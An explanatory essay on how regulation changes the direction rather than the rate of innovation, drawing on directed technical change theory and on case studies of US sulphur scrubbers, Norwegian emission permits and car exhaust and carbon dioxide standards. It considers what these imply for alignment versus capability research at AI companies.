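# How regulation changes the direction of innovation, and what that implies for alignment research at AI companies

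## How economists separate the direction of innovation from its rate

Regulation can change both how much firms invent and what they invent. The rate of innovation is the total amount of inventing, usually measured in patents, new products or research spending. The direction of innovation is how that total is divided among kinds of technology, such as cleaner engines versus more powerful ones, or safer products versus cheaper ones. Economists separate the two because a rule can lower the rate and still improve the direction, so a finding about one is not enough to determine the other.

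Most public argument about regulation concerns the rate of innovation, with opponents of a rule saying it will slow invention down, but for artificial intelligence the direction matters at least as much. AI companies do capability research, which makes their systems more powerful or useful, and alignment research, which tries to make the systems pursue the aims that developers and users intend. Some people who favour rules on these companies hope the rules would increase alignment research. Laws aimed at AI companies are too new to have a long record, so most of the evidence comes from older cases, among them power plants, cars, medicines and French labour law. That evidence is encouraging but rough. Blind (2016), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, concluded that rules protecting health, safety or the environment strongly affect the direction of innovation. Blind also called the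 evidence patchy, with effects on innovation often negative in the short term and often positive in the long term.

### Three ways for the safety share to rise

Suppose a firm employs 100 researchers, 20 of them on safety, and the government then introduces a safety rule. Here are three things that could happen next.

| | All researchers | On safety | On other work | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
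| Before the rule | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Firm moves people to safety | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Firm hires | 130 | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| Firm shrinks | 60 | 20 | 40 | 33% |

The share of researchers working on safety rises in all three firms. It rises most in the firm that shrinks, even though that firm adds no safety researchers. The other two firms both add safety researchers, but only the firm that moves people takes them from other work. Economists call it crowding out when one kind of research falls because its resources moved to another. The shrinking firm also does less other work, but the 40 people who left did not add to its safety research.

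Which column matters depends on the concern. Someone who thinks the danger is capabilities running ahead of safety may be content with a higher safety share, even in a smaller firm. Someone who thinks certain safety problems need more hours of work will look at the count, which did not rise in the firm that shrank.

### From Hicks to directed technical change

The British economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input such as labour becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. He called these inventions induced, and those that would have happened regardless of price changes autonomous. Economists now use "induced innovation" for any invention that responds to a change in prices, demand or rules. Hicks did not explain how a firm chooses between research projects. Economists tried to model that choice in the 1960s, but their results depended on the exact form of the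 ad hoc rules they assumed for the direction of research, as Daron Acemoglu (2023) recounts in *Distorted Innovation*.

From 1998 onward, Acemoglu and others built a theory called directed technical change, in which researchers pick projects for profit. Acemoglu's 2023 version has two technologies, such as a clean one and a dirty one, and a fixed number of scientists. A scientist who invents a new machine owns it and earns the profit from selling it, so each scientist works on whichever technology they expect to be more profitable.

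Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, describes two of the forces that set the direction of innovation. The price effect draws research toward scarce things, because machines earn more when the goods they help make sell for more. The market size effect draws research toward abundant things, because a machine with more users earns more. When something becomes scarce, the two effects pull in opposite directions. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily the economy can switch from one technology to the other. If σ is above 1, the market size effect is stronger. For example, if electric cars are a good substitute for petrol cars, a higher petrol price moves research away from petrol engines. If σ is below 1, the price effect is stronger, and research goes into getting more out of the scarce thing. Acemoglu (2024), in the lecture notes *14.452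 Economic Growth*, judges that the market size effect will often be the stronger one.

Past work in a field also makes the next invention in that field easier, and a parameter δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much. As long as δ is smaller than 1/σ, some research continues in both technologies. If δ is larger, nearly every starting point leads to only one technology advancing, which economists call lock-in. Even without lock-in, accumulated knowledge magnifies any push toward one technology. In Acemoglu's formula, the long-run ratio between the two technologies includes their relative research productivity raised to the power σ/(1−δσ). With σ at 2, a 1 percent advantage in research productivity grows into a lead of about 2 percent if δ is 0, and about 4 percent if δ is 0.25.

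When nobody charges a technology's maker for the harm it does to third parties, such as pollution, scientists earn as much from working on it as they would if it were harmless, so the market puts too much research into it. Much of Acemoglu's case for public action rests on this point. To correct the direction, officials need a rough estimate of the harm, but they don't have to guess which invention will succeed.

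Lock-in implies that only a very large push can redirect research, so moderate regulation would fail. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, argues that earlier models exaggerated the problem by ignoring the knowledge that new technologies take from old ones. Tesla's engineers, for example, built their first prototype from a petrol car by taking out the engine and filling the space with batteries. Donald uses citations between American patents to estimate how much knowledge flows across technologies, and finds enough to prevent lock-in in transport and electricity. Small reforms can then redirect research, but slowly. In Donald's simulation, a carbon price of $51, together with a research subsidy equal to a 30 percent tax credit, nearly doubles the long-run quality of clean technology relative to dirty. Half of the adjustment takes 83 years in transport and 97 in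 electricity. Few studies of a regulation follow firms for more than a decade or two, so they may find a small effect only because most of the adjustment has yet to happen.

### A firm with two uses for its budget

A much simpler model shows the mechanism inside one firm. The firm splits a fixed budget between safety research, s, and capability research, c. Safety research returns p_s times the square root of s, and capability research returns p_c times the square root of c. Here p_s and p_c stand for how well each kind of work pays, and the square roots stand for diminishing returns: the hundredth researcher on a topic adds less than the tenth. The firm does best when it can gain nothing by moving one more researcher across, which happens when p_s/(2√s) equals p_c/(2√c). Rearranging gives

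s/c = (p_s/p_c)²

If safety pays half as well as capability, the price ratio is 0.5, s/c is 0.25, and the firm puts 20 of its 100 researchers on safety. If the price ratio rises to 0.6, s/c rises to 0.36 and the safety share to about 26 percent. A 20 percent increase in safety's relative return thus increases safety research by about a third.

With a fixed budget, the new safety researchers had to come out of capability work. If the firm can instead hire as many people as it likes at the going salary, it hires on each side until the next researcher brings in just that salary, and hiring on one side no longer takes researchers from the other. If the ratio then rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because p_s went up, the firm ends with about 29 people on safety and still has 80 on capability. If it rises by the same amount because p_c went down, the firm keeps its 20 safety researchers and cuts capability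 to about 56. The safety share is 26 percent in all three cases, but the number of safety researchers is 26 with the fixed budget, 29 when p_s rises and 20 when p_c falls, so measuring only the share would not distinguish the cases.

One company can usually hire more researchers, but the number of people in the whole economy who can do the work may be limited. To the extent that it is, the extra research a regulation prompts comes at the expense of research elsewhere, as Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2002) explain in *Environmental Policy and Technological Change*. Acemoglu's theory assumes a fixed number of scientists, and therefore assumes crowding out. Finding out how much crowding out actually happens takes data.

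The two-way model uses a square root for convenience. If returns diminished more slowly (a power of 3/4), the same improvement would raise the safety share from 20 to 34 percent, and if they diminished faster (a power of 1/4), only to 24 percent. The model also leaves out accumulated knowledge and rivals, though a firm in a race may value capability mainly because of what its competitors are doing. It treats every project as either safety or capability, although some work serves both.

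The model also assumes that the firm already makes the best use of its money. Jaffe and colleagues describe an alternative in which firms follow rules of thumb, so a new constraint can prompt a firm to make a search that would have been worthwhile anyway. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde took up this idea in 1995, arguing that well-designed environmental rules can sometimes pay for themselves. Economists have mostly been sceptical. In one survey that Jaffe and colleagues cite, most of the regulated firms, including Porter's success stories, reported that regulation cost them money on balance.

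### What each kind of rule does to the firm

A performance standard, such as a limit on pollution per mile, sets a required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. It changes behaviour only if it is binding, meaning stricter than what firms already achieve. In the model, p_s is very high until the firm complies and then drops back, so the firm has little reason to go past the limit unless it expects the limit to tighten. Regulators also have trouble choosing the level because, as Jaffe and colleagues observe, they can assume that some improvement is possible but cannot know how much.

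A technology mandate requires a particular device or method. It raises the return on making that device cheaper and removes most of the return on alternatives, so it tends to freeze development. Jaffe and colleagues point out that rules demanding the best available technology create a perverse incentive, because a firm that invents a better method may then face a stricter standard. An outside supplier has more reason to innovate, since it can patent the better equipment and sell it to everyone who has to comply.

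A tax on harm, or a market in permits to cause it, charges for every unit of harm, so p_s stays up even when the firm is already clean. But as better technology spreads, the permit price falls, and so does the incentive to adopt the technology. Economists have tried to rank taxes, permits and standards by how much innovation they cause, but no ranking holds in general, partly because taxes and standards each have two opposite effects on research. They raise the cost of doing things the old way, which makes research more worthwhile, but they also reduce the firm's output, which leaves less to gain from research. If the second effect is large enough, the firm's whole research budget shrinks.

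Under premarket approval, a firm may sell a product only after a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Delay and the risk of refusal lower p_c. The return on safety work rises, at least for work that produces the evidence the regulator accepts, which need not be the work that most reduces harm. Total research may fall because fewer projects are worth starting. In *Incentives to Innovate and Social Harm*, Immordino, Pagano and Polo call this loss of research "average deterrence" and the steering of how firms use an innovation "marginal deterrence". In their model, the best policy tightens as harm becomes more likely, from no rule to penalties, then lenient approval, then strict approval.

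Liability is the duty to pay damages after a product causes harm. It adds the damages avoided to p_s and lowers p_c for products with uncertain hazards. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah report in *Regulation and Innovation* that strict liability may deter radical innovation, while moderate liability can encourage innovation by making customers more confident in new products.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares liability with taxes and bans in a model prompted by the debate on AI, in which people learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it. Liability often does better than a ban because it leads firms to account for possible harm before any appears. Gans also finds a reason to put more research into the leading technology even though it may be harmful, since it might improve enough to be worth having anyway. That conclusion is easier to accept for moderate harms,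 and Gans's main case caps the harm at twice the gain from a single improvement.

Rules can also prompt research that regulators did not want. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah distinguish compliance innovation, which meets a rule, from circumventive innovation, which finds a way around it. They associate circumventive innovation with narrowly written rules.

### Counting inventions by kind

To measure direction, researchers need inventions sorted by type. They usually use patents, because patent offices publish them with dates, owners and technical classes. Among the studies Acemoglu reviews, one sorts car patents into clean and dirty, one uses the text of patents to identify automation, and one counts clinical trials of vaccines. Because accumulated knowledge matters in the theory, economists also add a firm's past patents into a stock and discount the older ones, by 20 percent a year in Acemoglu's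 own estimates.

All of these measures have faults. Firms never patent many of their inventions, and most inventions never reach the market. A plain count gives a trivial patent the same weight as an important one. Researchers therefore often weight patents by citations from later patents, but recent patents have had little time to collect any. Searches of patent text can find inventions that the official classes miss, but they depend on the choice of words, and a firm may start to write "safety" into its patents once the word becomes useful.

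Clinical trials are closer to a finished product, but they exist only in medicine, and they don't always rise and fall with patents. When American policy enlarged the market for certain vaccines, trials rose about two and a half times, but patents did not rise. Acemoglu suggests that the necessary knowledge may already have existed. Research spending includes work that firms never patent, but it measures effort rather than results and depends on what each firm counts as safety. AI companies publish much of their alignment work as papers or keep it in-house, so a patent count could miss most of the work that matters.

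### Comparing firms with and without the rule

Research also changes for reasons other than regulation, so even a perfect count would not show what a rule did. Economists commonly address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a rule affects with the change over the same period in a similar group that it does not. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular design of its kind. *Difference-in-Differences Methodology* (2019) uses the standard example, in which David Card and Alan Krueger compared New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not.

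Suppose regulated firms file 10 safety patents a year before a rule and 18 after it, while similar unregulated firms go from 12 to 15. The regulated firms gained 8 and the others gained 3, so the estimated effect of the rule is 5 more safety patents a year. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the two groups moved together in the years before the rule. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still not proven. To tell whether firms moved researchers from other work into safety, hired more people, or shrank, researchers also have to repeat the calculation for the firms' other research.

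*Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2025) describes the basic difference-in-differences design, which has two periods and an untreated group that never comes under the rule. But rules often reach firms at different dates. The regression economists long used in such cases can mislead, because it compares firms that came under the rule later with firms that came under it early, which may still be adjusting.

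Another difficulty is that researchers can change employers. If regulated firms hire ten safety researchers away from their unregulated competitors, the regulated group gains ten and the unregulated group loses ten. Difference-in-differences then gives an estimated effect of twenty, although nobody new has started to work on safety.

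## Sulphur scrubbers at American power plants

Most coal contains sulphur, which becomes sulphur dioxide when the coal burns. The gas irritates the throat and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes it from a power plant's exhaust. The most common type passes the exhaust through wet limestone, which binds the gas. Some London power stations had scrubbers as early as 1926, but American utilities bought almost none before the 1970s. Instead, they built taller chimneys to spread the gas over a wider area, or bought coal with less sulphur. Early scrubbers were hard to run. Deposits blocked some units so badly that crews cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite, as Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell report in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (2005).

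A scrubber costs a utility money and produces almost nothing it can sell, so the demand for scrubbers comes from regulation. In 1990 the United States changed the kind of rule it used, which lets economists compare inventions from before and after the change.

### From a required device to a price

In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited how much sulphur dioxide a new plant could emit for each unit of heat in its fuel. Many plants could comply by burning low-sulphur coal. Congress closed off that option in 1977, partly to protect miners in states with high-sulphur coal. Plants begun after September 1978 generally had to remove 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide, or 70 percent if their emissions were already very low. This was formally a performance standard, but only a scrubber could meet it, so it worked like a technology mandate. Older plants were exempt, which gave utilities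 a reason to keep them running.

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act repealed the 90 percent requirement and created a market in permits, each allowing one ton of sulphur dioxide. Utilities received a fixed number of permits and could buy or sell them. The market began in 1995 with roughly 260 of the dirtiest generating units and expanded in 2000 to more than 2,000, with total emissions capped at about half their 1980 level. A utility could now install a scrubber, switch coal or buy permits, whichever cost least.

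Suppose a plant would emit 100,000 tons a year without controls, and its present scrubber removes 90 percent of that. One inventor offers a scrubber that also removes 90 percent but costs $500,000 less a year to run. Another offers one that removes 95 percent and costs the same as the present one. The table gives the yearly value of each invention to the plant.

| | 90 percent mandate | Permits at $100 a ton | Permits at $300 a ton |
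|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper scrubber | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Better scrubber | $0 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |

Under the mandate, the plant has already complied, so it gains nothing by removing another 5,000 tons. Under the permit market, removing that much would let it sell 5,000 permits or avoid buying them. An inventor who expects to sell scrubbers to such plants will therefore work only on lowering cost under the mandate, but on both lowering cost and increasing removal under permits. How much effort goes into removal depends on the permit price.

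The mandate also created the perverse incentive that Jaffe and colleagues describe, in which a better method invites a stricter standard. There was a weak incentive in the other direction too, because from 1987 the EPA told applicants for certain new-plant permits to consider the most stringent technology available first and reject it only if it was infeasible. A supplier with a better scrubber could hope to benefit from this rule.

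Permits also have a drawback for inventors that the table leaves out. Unlike a mandate, a permit market does not guarantee that anyone will buy scrubbers. If a plant switches to low-sulphur coal instead, neither invention is worth anything to it.

### Matching patents to power plants

The economist David Popp tested this reasoning in *Pollution control innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003). The working paper, Popp (2001), gives the full estimates. Popp collected American patents on sulphur dioxide control from 1900 to 1997 and found no increase after 1990. Their share of all successful American patent applications continued to fall.

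A count of scrubber patents does not distinguish those that make scrubbers cheaper from those that help them remove more sulphur dioxide. Popp therefore used a government survey of the scrubbers themselves, which recorded when each unit started, how much sulphur dioxide it removed and what it cost to run. After dropping some outdated or poorly matched units, Popp analysed removal at 180 scrubbers.

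The simplest evidence is that many plants removed only as much sulphur as the 1977 rules required. Of the 41 scrubbers installed under those rules, 18 removed exactly 90 percent and only 7 removed 95 percent or more. Of the 26 installed under the 1990 law, 19 removed 95 percent or more. Raising removal from 90 to 95 percent halves the remaining pollution.

Popp then combined the patents into a stock that discounts older patents and gives new ones little weight at first, because ideas take time to spread. In the main version, a patent's weight peaks after four years. Popp estimated how the stock available when a scrubber was installed affected that scrubber's performance, controlling for the price of low-sulphur coal, the sulphur content of the plant's coal and the rules the plant faced. Because the same rules influence both patents and scrubbers, Popp replaced the actual stock with the one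 predicted from rules, prices and a time trend.

| | Patents before 1990 | Patents of the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Added removal from one patent, after four years | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.024 percentage points |
| Added removal from a year's patents | 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points | 1.58 percentage points |
| Yearly saving per scrubber from one patent, after four years | $4,077 | $6,445 |

Patents from before 1990 had no statistically detectable effect on sulphur removal, but they did reduce running costs. An average scrubber cost $3.05 million a year to run. One patent saved little of that, but inventors obtained about 70 a year, which together would cut each scrubber's running costs by nearly a tenth. Popp estimates that a typical pre-1990 patent saved the industry about $6 million over the life of its scrubbers. American companies spent about $1.5 million on research for each patent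 they obtained, so the research was worth doing.

The difference in sulphur removal between the two periods remains when Popp changes his assumptions about how fast patents spread and become obsolete. But if he assumes that old patents lose their value slowly, the 1990s patents no longer save more money than the earlier ones.

### Did inventors change, or did buyers?

Popp measured the scrubbers that plants bought. A plant required to remove 90 percent of its sulphur had no reason to buy a scrubber that removed 95 percent, so the older patents might have contained better technology that nobody needed yet. Popp checked this by assuming that patents took 17 years to reach their full effect, so that inventions from the late 1970s would matter most in the mid-1990s. The older patents still added almost nothing to sulphur removal.

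The engineering history fits Popp's account less well. According to Taylor and colleagues, the best wet scrubbers already removed 95 percent by 1989, before Congress passed the permit law. The cost of building a scrubber for a standard plant halved over about twenty years, mostly before 1990. Popp's own sample includes seven scrubbers from the 1977 regime that removed at least 95 percent. It seems fairly clear that permits led plants to buy better scrubbers, but less certain how far they led inventors to work on different problems. Popp's stock of 1990s patents starts at zero and grows every year, so the estimate could include the effect of anything else that improved scrubbers during the decade. The sample also has only 26 scrubbers from the permit regime.

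Taylor and colleagues also found that the older rules strongly affected which technologies inventors worked on. Inventors had filed no more than four patents a year on sulphur dioxide control before 1970, although the government had been paying for research since the 1950s. From 1970 the number never fell below 76. After the 1979 standard put the 90 percent rule into effect, new plants could no longer comply by cleaning coal, which removes less than 30 percent of the sulphur. Patents on coal cleaning then fell steeply, while work on dry scrubbers, a cheaper type that removes 80 to 90 percent, grew. So a strict rule moved research toward methods that removed more sulphur, even if it gave no reward for going beyond 90 percent.

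Under the 1990 law, utilities met their limits mostly by switching to lower-sulphur coal at many plants and installing very effective wet scrubbers at a few, which left little demand for options in between, such as dry scrubbers. Suppliers who had expected Congress to require cheap scrubbers at old plants were left without that market. Patents had peaked in 1988, during a failed attempt to pass such a law, so inventors had responded to a rule that never took effect.

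### Why the permit market produced so few inventions

Forecasters had expected permits to sell for $250 to $350 a ton in the first phase, but the price fell to around $100. In the example above, the lower price cuts the value of the better scrubber by about two thirds. Low-sulphur coal had also become much cheaper because the government had deregulated the railways that carried it from the western states. Popp cites an estimate that switching fuel accounted for 55 percent of the 1995 cut in emissions and scrubbers for the rest.

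For *The "advancedness" of knowledge in pollution-saving technological change*, Grover (2012) interviewed people who had worked on sulphur at power plants and examined 16,000 reports of how plants complied between 1996 and 2005. Grover concludes that plants complied mostly by using existing methods and that advanced pollution-control technology played a minor part. In the terms of directed technical change, low-sulphur coal was a close substitute for scrubbing, so the market for scrubber inventions shrank when that coal got cheaper.

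Other studies also find little sustained innovation under permits. Scrubbers installed under the 1990 law were cheaper to buy and run than older ones, but *Technological change for sulfur dioxide scrubbers under market-based regulation* describes this as a one-time drop in cost. Margaret Taylor later compared the sulphur market with a market for nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power plants. Berkeley Lab, the American research laboratory where Taylor worked, reports that patents peaked before each programme and fell to levels not seen since 1970 once trading began. Taylor attributes much of this to low permit prices, which led inventors to expect small returns.

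These results do not contradict Popp's, since Popp also found fewer patents. But as with the shrinking firm in the earlier example, the direction of research can improve even if the amount of useful research grows little.

### What changed besides the instrument

Too much else changed between the 1980s and 1990s for a comparison of the two decades' scrubbers to be a clean test of mandates against markets, though it is often treated as one. The 1990 law brought in old plants that the earlier rules had not covered. It also gave extra permits to plants that installed equipment removing at least 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide, so it subsidised good scrubbers as well as putting a price on emissions. Public agencies wound down their scrubber research during the 1990s because the technology had matured. A scrubber that removes 95 percent also leaves inventors little room for improvement, which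 might have reduced patenting under any rule. Finally, Congress repealed the old requirement for the whole country at once, so Popp had no similar group of American plants still under it, which a difference-in-differences study would need.

Evidence from other technologies and countries partly supports this account. Hounshell and co-authors studied patents for nitrogen oxide controls from Japan, Germany and the United States, and found that innovation came only after governments had imposed strict rules. The evidence on permit markets is more mixed. Calel's *Adopt or Innovate* notes that earlier markets mostly spread existing techniques, but finds that British firms in the European Union's carbon market responded by innovating more. A price on pollution can evidently prompt new inventions, though the American sulphur market did so only weakly.

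### Direct rules and patents in Norway

A Norwegian study seems at first to contradict Popp. Economists often argue that direct rules, such as fixed emission limits, give firms little reason to innovate. *Can non-market regulations spur innovations in environmental technologies?* (Klemetsen, Bye and Raknerud, 2013) tested that claim on 3,709 Norwegian firms between 1993 and 2010. Of these, 707 held non-tradable emission permits. Inspectors visited these firms and recorded any violations as minor or serious. A firm with a violation received a warning letter and risked a fine, prosecution or the loss of its permit.

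Firms facing a greater threat of sanctions applied for more environmental patents. In one version of the estimate, each step up in the severity of violations raised the chance that a firm would apply for at least one such patent that year by 1.8 percentage points. That is a large effect, because firms applied in only about 3 percent of the years in the sample. The estimate stayed the same when the economists allowed for permanent differences between firms. The agency's risk rating for a firm, which determines how often inspectors visit, had no clear effect of its own. The published version, *Can Direct Regulations Spur Innovations in Environmental Technologies?* (2018), reports a stronger result for granted patents.

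The study has two weaknesses. Rebuilding a production process might lead a firm both to break its permit and to file patents, and the authors acknowledge that they could not rule out such a hidden cause. They also define environmental patents broadly, counting 3,082 of the 7,823 Norwegian applications in the period.

Even taken at face value, the result fits with Popp's. Klemetsen and colleagues counted environmental patents and did not measure whether the inventions made production cleaner or only made compliance cheaper. Popp also found many patents under direct rules, and they lowered costs. In a later summary of their work, Klemetsen and colleagues write that direct rules push firms to minimise the cost of reaching a given level of pollution. A Norwegian firm with a serious violation also had more reason to want a cleaner process, because it still had to improve before it complied, while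 an American plant with a 90 percent scrubber had already complied.

The two studies do suggest that the design of a direct rule matters. In 2000 the Norwegian environment agency banned an old, polluting method of making aluminium, with effect from 2007. Some plants bought the cleaner alternative, but an Alcoa plant developed a cleaner version of the old method, which the company patented and sold abroad. Klemetsen and colleagues conclude that regulators who want innovation should ban a dirty technology and let firms find a replacement. The American rule of 1977 in effect required new plants to use a particular replacement.

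## Exhaust and carbon dioxide standards for cars

The American exhaust limits of 1970 came close to what Klemetsen and colleagues recommend. Congress set limits that no car on the market could meet and left carmakers to work out how to meet them. Since then, governments in Europe, Japan and the United States have also limited how much fuel new cars may use or how much carbon dioxide they may emit. Economists have used patents to study both kinds of rule. The carbon dioxide studies are more informative about the direction of innovation because they include patents on both old and new technology, which makes it possible to check for crowding out.

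### A target that no existing device could meet

A petrol engine gives off carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and nitrogen oxides, which harm health and contribute to smog. In the 1960s carmakers met the first limits, set by California and then by the federal government, mainly by adjusting their engines. The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act were much stricter, requiring new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975 than in 1970, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976 than in 1971.

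Economists call this technology forcing, which means that a regulator sets a target existing technology cannot reach and expects firms to invent something that can. Unlike the scrubber rule of 1977, the car rule let firms choose how to meet the target. The Supreme Court upheld targets of this kind in 1976, in a case about an electricity company.

The auto industry objected to tighter emission limits. In 1969 Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, gave a paper called "We've done the job—What's Next?", which put the cost of further reductions at $10 billion (Ann Johnson, *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2016). Lee Iacocca and other executives warned that the 1970 limits could stop car production.

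Carmakers eventually met the limits with the catalytic converter, a chamber in the exhaust system lined with metals that speed up chemical reactions. It turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, turns hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water, and splits nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and oxygen. Adjusting the engine was not enough, because a hotter engine burns hydrocarbons more completely but also produces more nitrogen oxides.

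Oil companies added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, but the lead coated the metals in the converter and stopped them working, so it had to be removed from the fuel. The converter also needed a steady temperature and a predictable mix of gases, so carmakers added sensors and electronic controls. This was one of the main ways computers came into cars, though nobody had planned it.

Carmakers first installed converters in 1975, to meet a weaker interim standard, and more advanced ones that treated all three pollutants in 1981. By then Congress had postponed the original deadlines to 1980 and 1981 and relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. Technology forcing is generally difficult because, if every firm misses the deadline, the government can enforce the law only by stopping production, and firms know that it is unlikely to do so. Still, the delays lasted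 about five years, and by 2001 new cars had equipment that could remove more than 95 percent of all three pollutants.

### Who invented the emission controls

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) collected 2,098 American patents on car emission control, which firms applied for between 1970 and 1998, for *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, began to fall in the middle of the decade and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s. They rose again as California and then Congress tightened the limits.

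Lee and colleagues measured the strictness of the rules by the estimated cost of the equipment each car needed. They found that patents increased with this cost in 1970 to 1973 and in 1990 to 1993, just after the two laws that set targets beyond existing technology. They found no such increase in the years between, when Congress postponed its targets or left them alone. An extra dollar of equipment per car was associated with about 6 percent more patents in the early 1970s and 0.3 percent more in the early 1990s. Lee and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the stricter law of 1970 had more effect. But equipment cost far less in the early 1970s, so a dollar was a much larger proportional increase then.

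Suppliers, including the chemical firm Engelhard, the glassmaker Corning and the German parts maker Bosch, filed roughly 1,150 of the patents, and carmakers filed roughly 950. The law placed no duty on suppliers, but it gave them a market. Both groups responded in both periods. Companies also tried different solutions. Ford used a converter with a single solid core, and General Motors used one filled with pellets. Honda and Chrysler brought out new engines in 1975 that they hoped would make the converter unnecessary. A law requiring a particular technology would have prevented most of these experiments.

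Lee and colleagues also tested Porter's idea that strict rules give domestic firms an advantage. After controlling for the number of patents foreign firms filed, they found only weak evidence of an extra response among American firms, and only in the early 1970s.

All carmakers selling in the United States faced the same standards at the same time, so Lee and colleagues could compare periods but had no group of firms outside the rules for comparison. The standards very probably increased research on cleaner exhaust and shifted it from engine adjustments to converters, but Lee and colleagues say they do not know whether the additional research came at the expense of other research.

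### Fuel prices and a firm's own past

Converters cannot remove carbon dioxide, which burning petrol always produces in quantities too large to capture on board. To cut emissions, a carmaker can make engines that burn less fuel or replace the engine. Economists therefore sort car patents into "clean" ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and "dirty" ones, for the internal combustion engine. They call dirty patents that improve the engine's efficiency "grey".

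Much of this work builds on *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016), which uses patents from 80 countries to study whether firms redirect their research when fuel becomes more expensive. Fuel prices differ between countries, so the study uses an average price for each firm. The average is weighted towards the countries where the firm had filed its patents, since a firm that protects its inventions in a country probably expects to sell there.

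They found that a 10 percent rise in fuel prices, including tax, led firms to file about 10 percent more clean patents and 5 percent fewer dirty ones (elasticities of about 1.0 and −0.5). Acemoglu's theory predicts this pattern when clean and dirty cars are good substitutes.

Aghion and colleagues also found that research is path dependent. Firms tend to do dirty research if they have done it before or if their inventors work near others who do it, and the same is true of clean research. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, estimated the effect of a firm's past research using the same patent classes. A firm with 10 percent more accumulated clean knowledge files about 10 percent more new clean patents, and a firm with 10 percent more dirty knowledge files about 11 percent more dirty patents but no more clean ones.

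Some of this may reflect lasting differences between firms, since a company that is good at making batteries will have both past and present battery patents. The main estimates account for how often a firm patented before 2000, but not for a particular talent for clean technology. Even so, the pull of past patents is large, and it favoured the combustion engine, which had a head start of about a century. So Aghion and colleagues simulated how high a carbon tax would have to be for clean technology to overtake dirty technology.

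### How much improvement a standard still requires

Most large car markets have standards for fuel economy or carbon dioxide, which usually apply to the average of all the new cars a manufacturer sells in a year. Crabb and Johnson (2010) and Vollebergh (2010) found no effect of fuel economy standards on patenting of cleaner cars. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2021), the working-paper version of a later study, point out that standards for air pollution from cars had increased patenting, so it would be odd if fuel economy standards worked differently.

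Rozendaal and Vollebergh think that earlier studies were wrong to use the level of the standard, in either the current year or an earlier one, as their measure, because it doesn't show whether the standard was binding. For most of the period those studies covered, it was not. The European Union had only voluntary targets until 2009. American standards had been compulsory since the 1970s, but the average firm already met them until the government moved to much stricter ones in about 2010.

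The timing was also wrong. Governments announce a standard years before they enforce it, and a firm that wants to be ready has to start its research at the announcement. A study that looks for new patents when the standard takes effect may miss most of the research.

Rozendaal and Vollebergh instead measured the improvement that a standard still required each year:

stringency = (current average emissions − target) / (years left until the target applies)

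The measure is zero whenever the target was voluntary or the average manufacturer already met it. In 2009, for example, the European Union announced a compulsory target of 130 grams per kilometre for 2015. New cars then averaged 145.7 grams, so manufacturers had to cut 15.7 grams in six years, or 2.62 grams a year. If they had made no progress by 2012, the measure would have doubled to 5.23 grams a year.

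Their data cover 3,646 patent holders and 34,622 inventions from 2000 to 2016. They counted only inventions that someone had tried to patent in Europe, Japan and the United States, since people rarely pay to file in all three unless they think an invention is valuable. Most of the patent holders supply parts or do research rather than make cars.

They then estimated each firm's exposure to the European, Japanese and American standards from where it had filed patents before 2000. A supplier that had filed mainly in Japan, for example, counts as facing mostly the Japanese standard. This lets them compare firms that faced different amounts of pressure in the same year, which Lee and colleagues could not do. But the comparison is weaker than the number of firms suggests, because almost half had no patents before 2000 and were assigned the average exposure.

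### More electric patents, but no fewer petrol ones

The table gives the estimated effects of the standard, the fuel tax and the price of fuel before tax, expressed as elasticities. An asterisk marks those that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. For standards, the elasticity is with respect to one plus the stringency measure, because the measure itself is often zero.

| Kind of patent | Standard | Fuel tax | Fuel price before tax |
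|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 0.191* | 0.284* | −0.316 |
| Electric | 0.297* | 0.202 | −0.758 |
| Hydrogen and fuel cells | 0.223* | 0.150 | 0.185 |
| Hybrid | 0.130 | −0.379 | −2.214* |
| All dirty | 0.096 | −0.137 | −0.582 |
| Grey (more efficient engines) | 0.115 | −0.005 | 0.417 |
| Other dirty | 0.048 | −0.246 | −1.024* |

The model predicts that raising a standard's required improvement from 2 to 3 grams a year would increase clean patents by about 6 percent and electric ones by about 9 percent. Rozendaal and Vollebergh estimate that without any standards firms would have filed 2,041 fewer clean patents between 2001 and 2016, about an eighth of the total. Japanese standards account for about half of that difference, and European and American standards for about a quarter each. The true number may be higher, since the calculation leaves out later patents that built on the additional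 ones.

Dirty patents did not fall. The estimated effect on them is slightly positive, and even at the lower edge of its margin of error, a 10 percent rise in the measure of stringency would have reduced them by only about 0.3 percent. In the earlier example of a firm with 100 researchers, this looks like the firm that hires more researchers rather than the one that reassigns the ones it has. It is the best evidence so far that a rule can increase one kind of research without reducing the competing kind.

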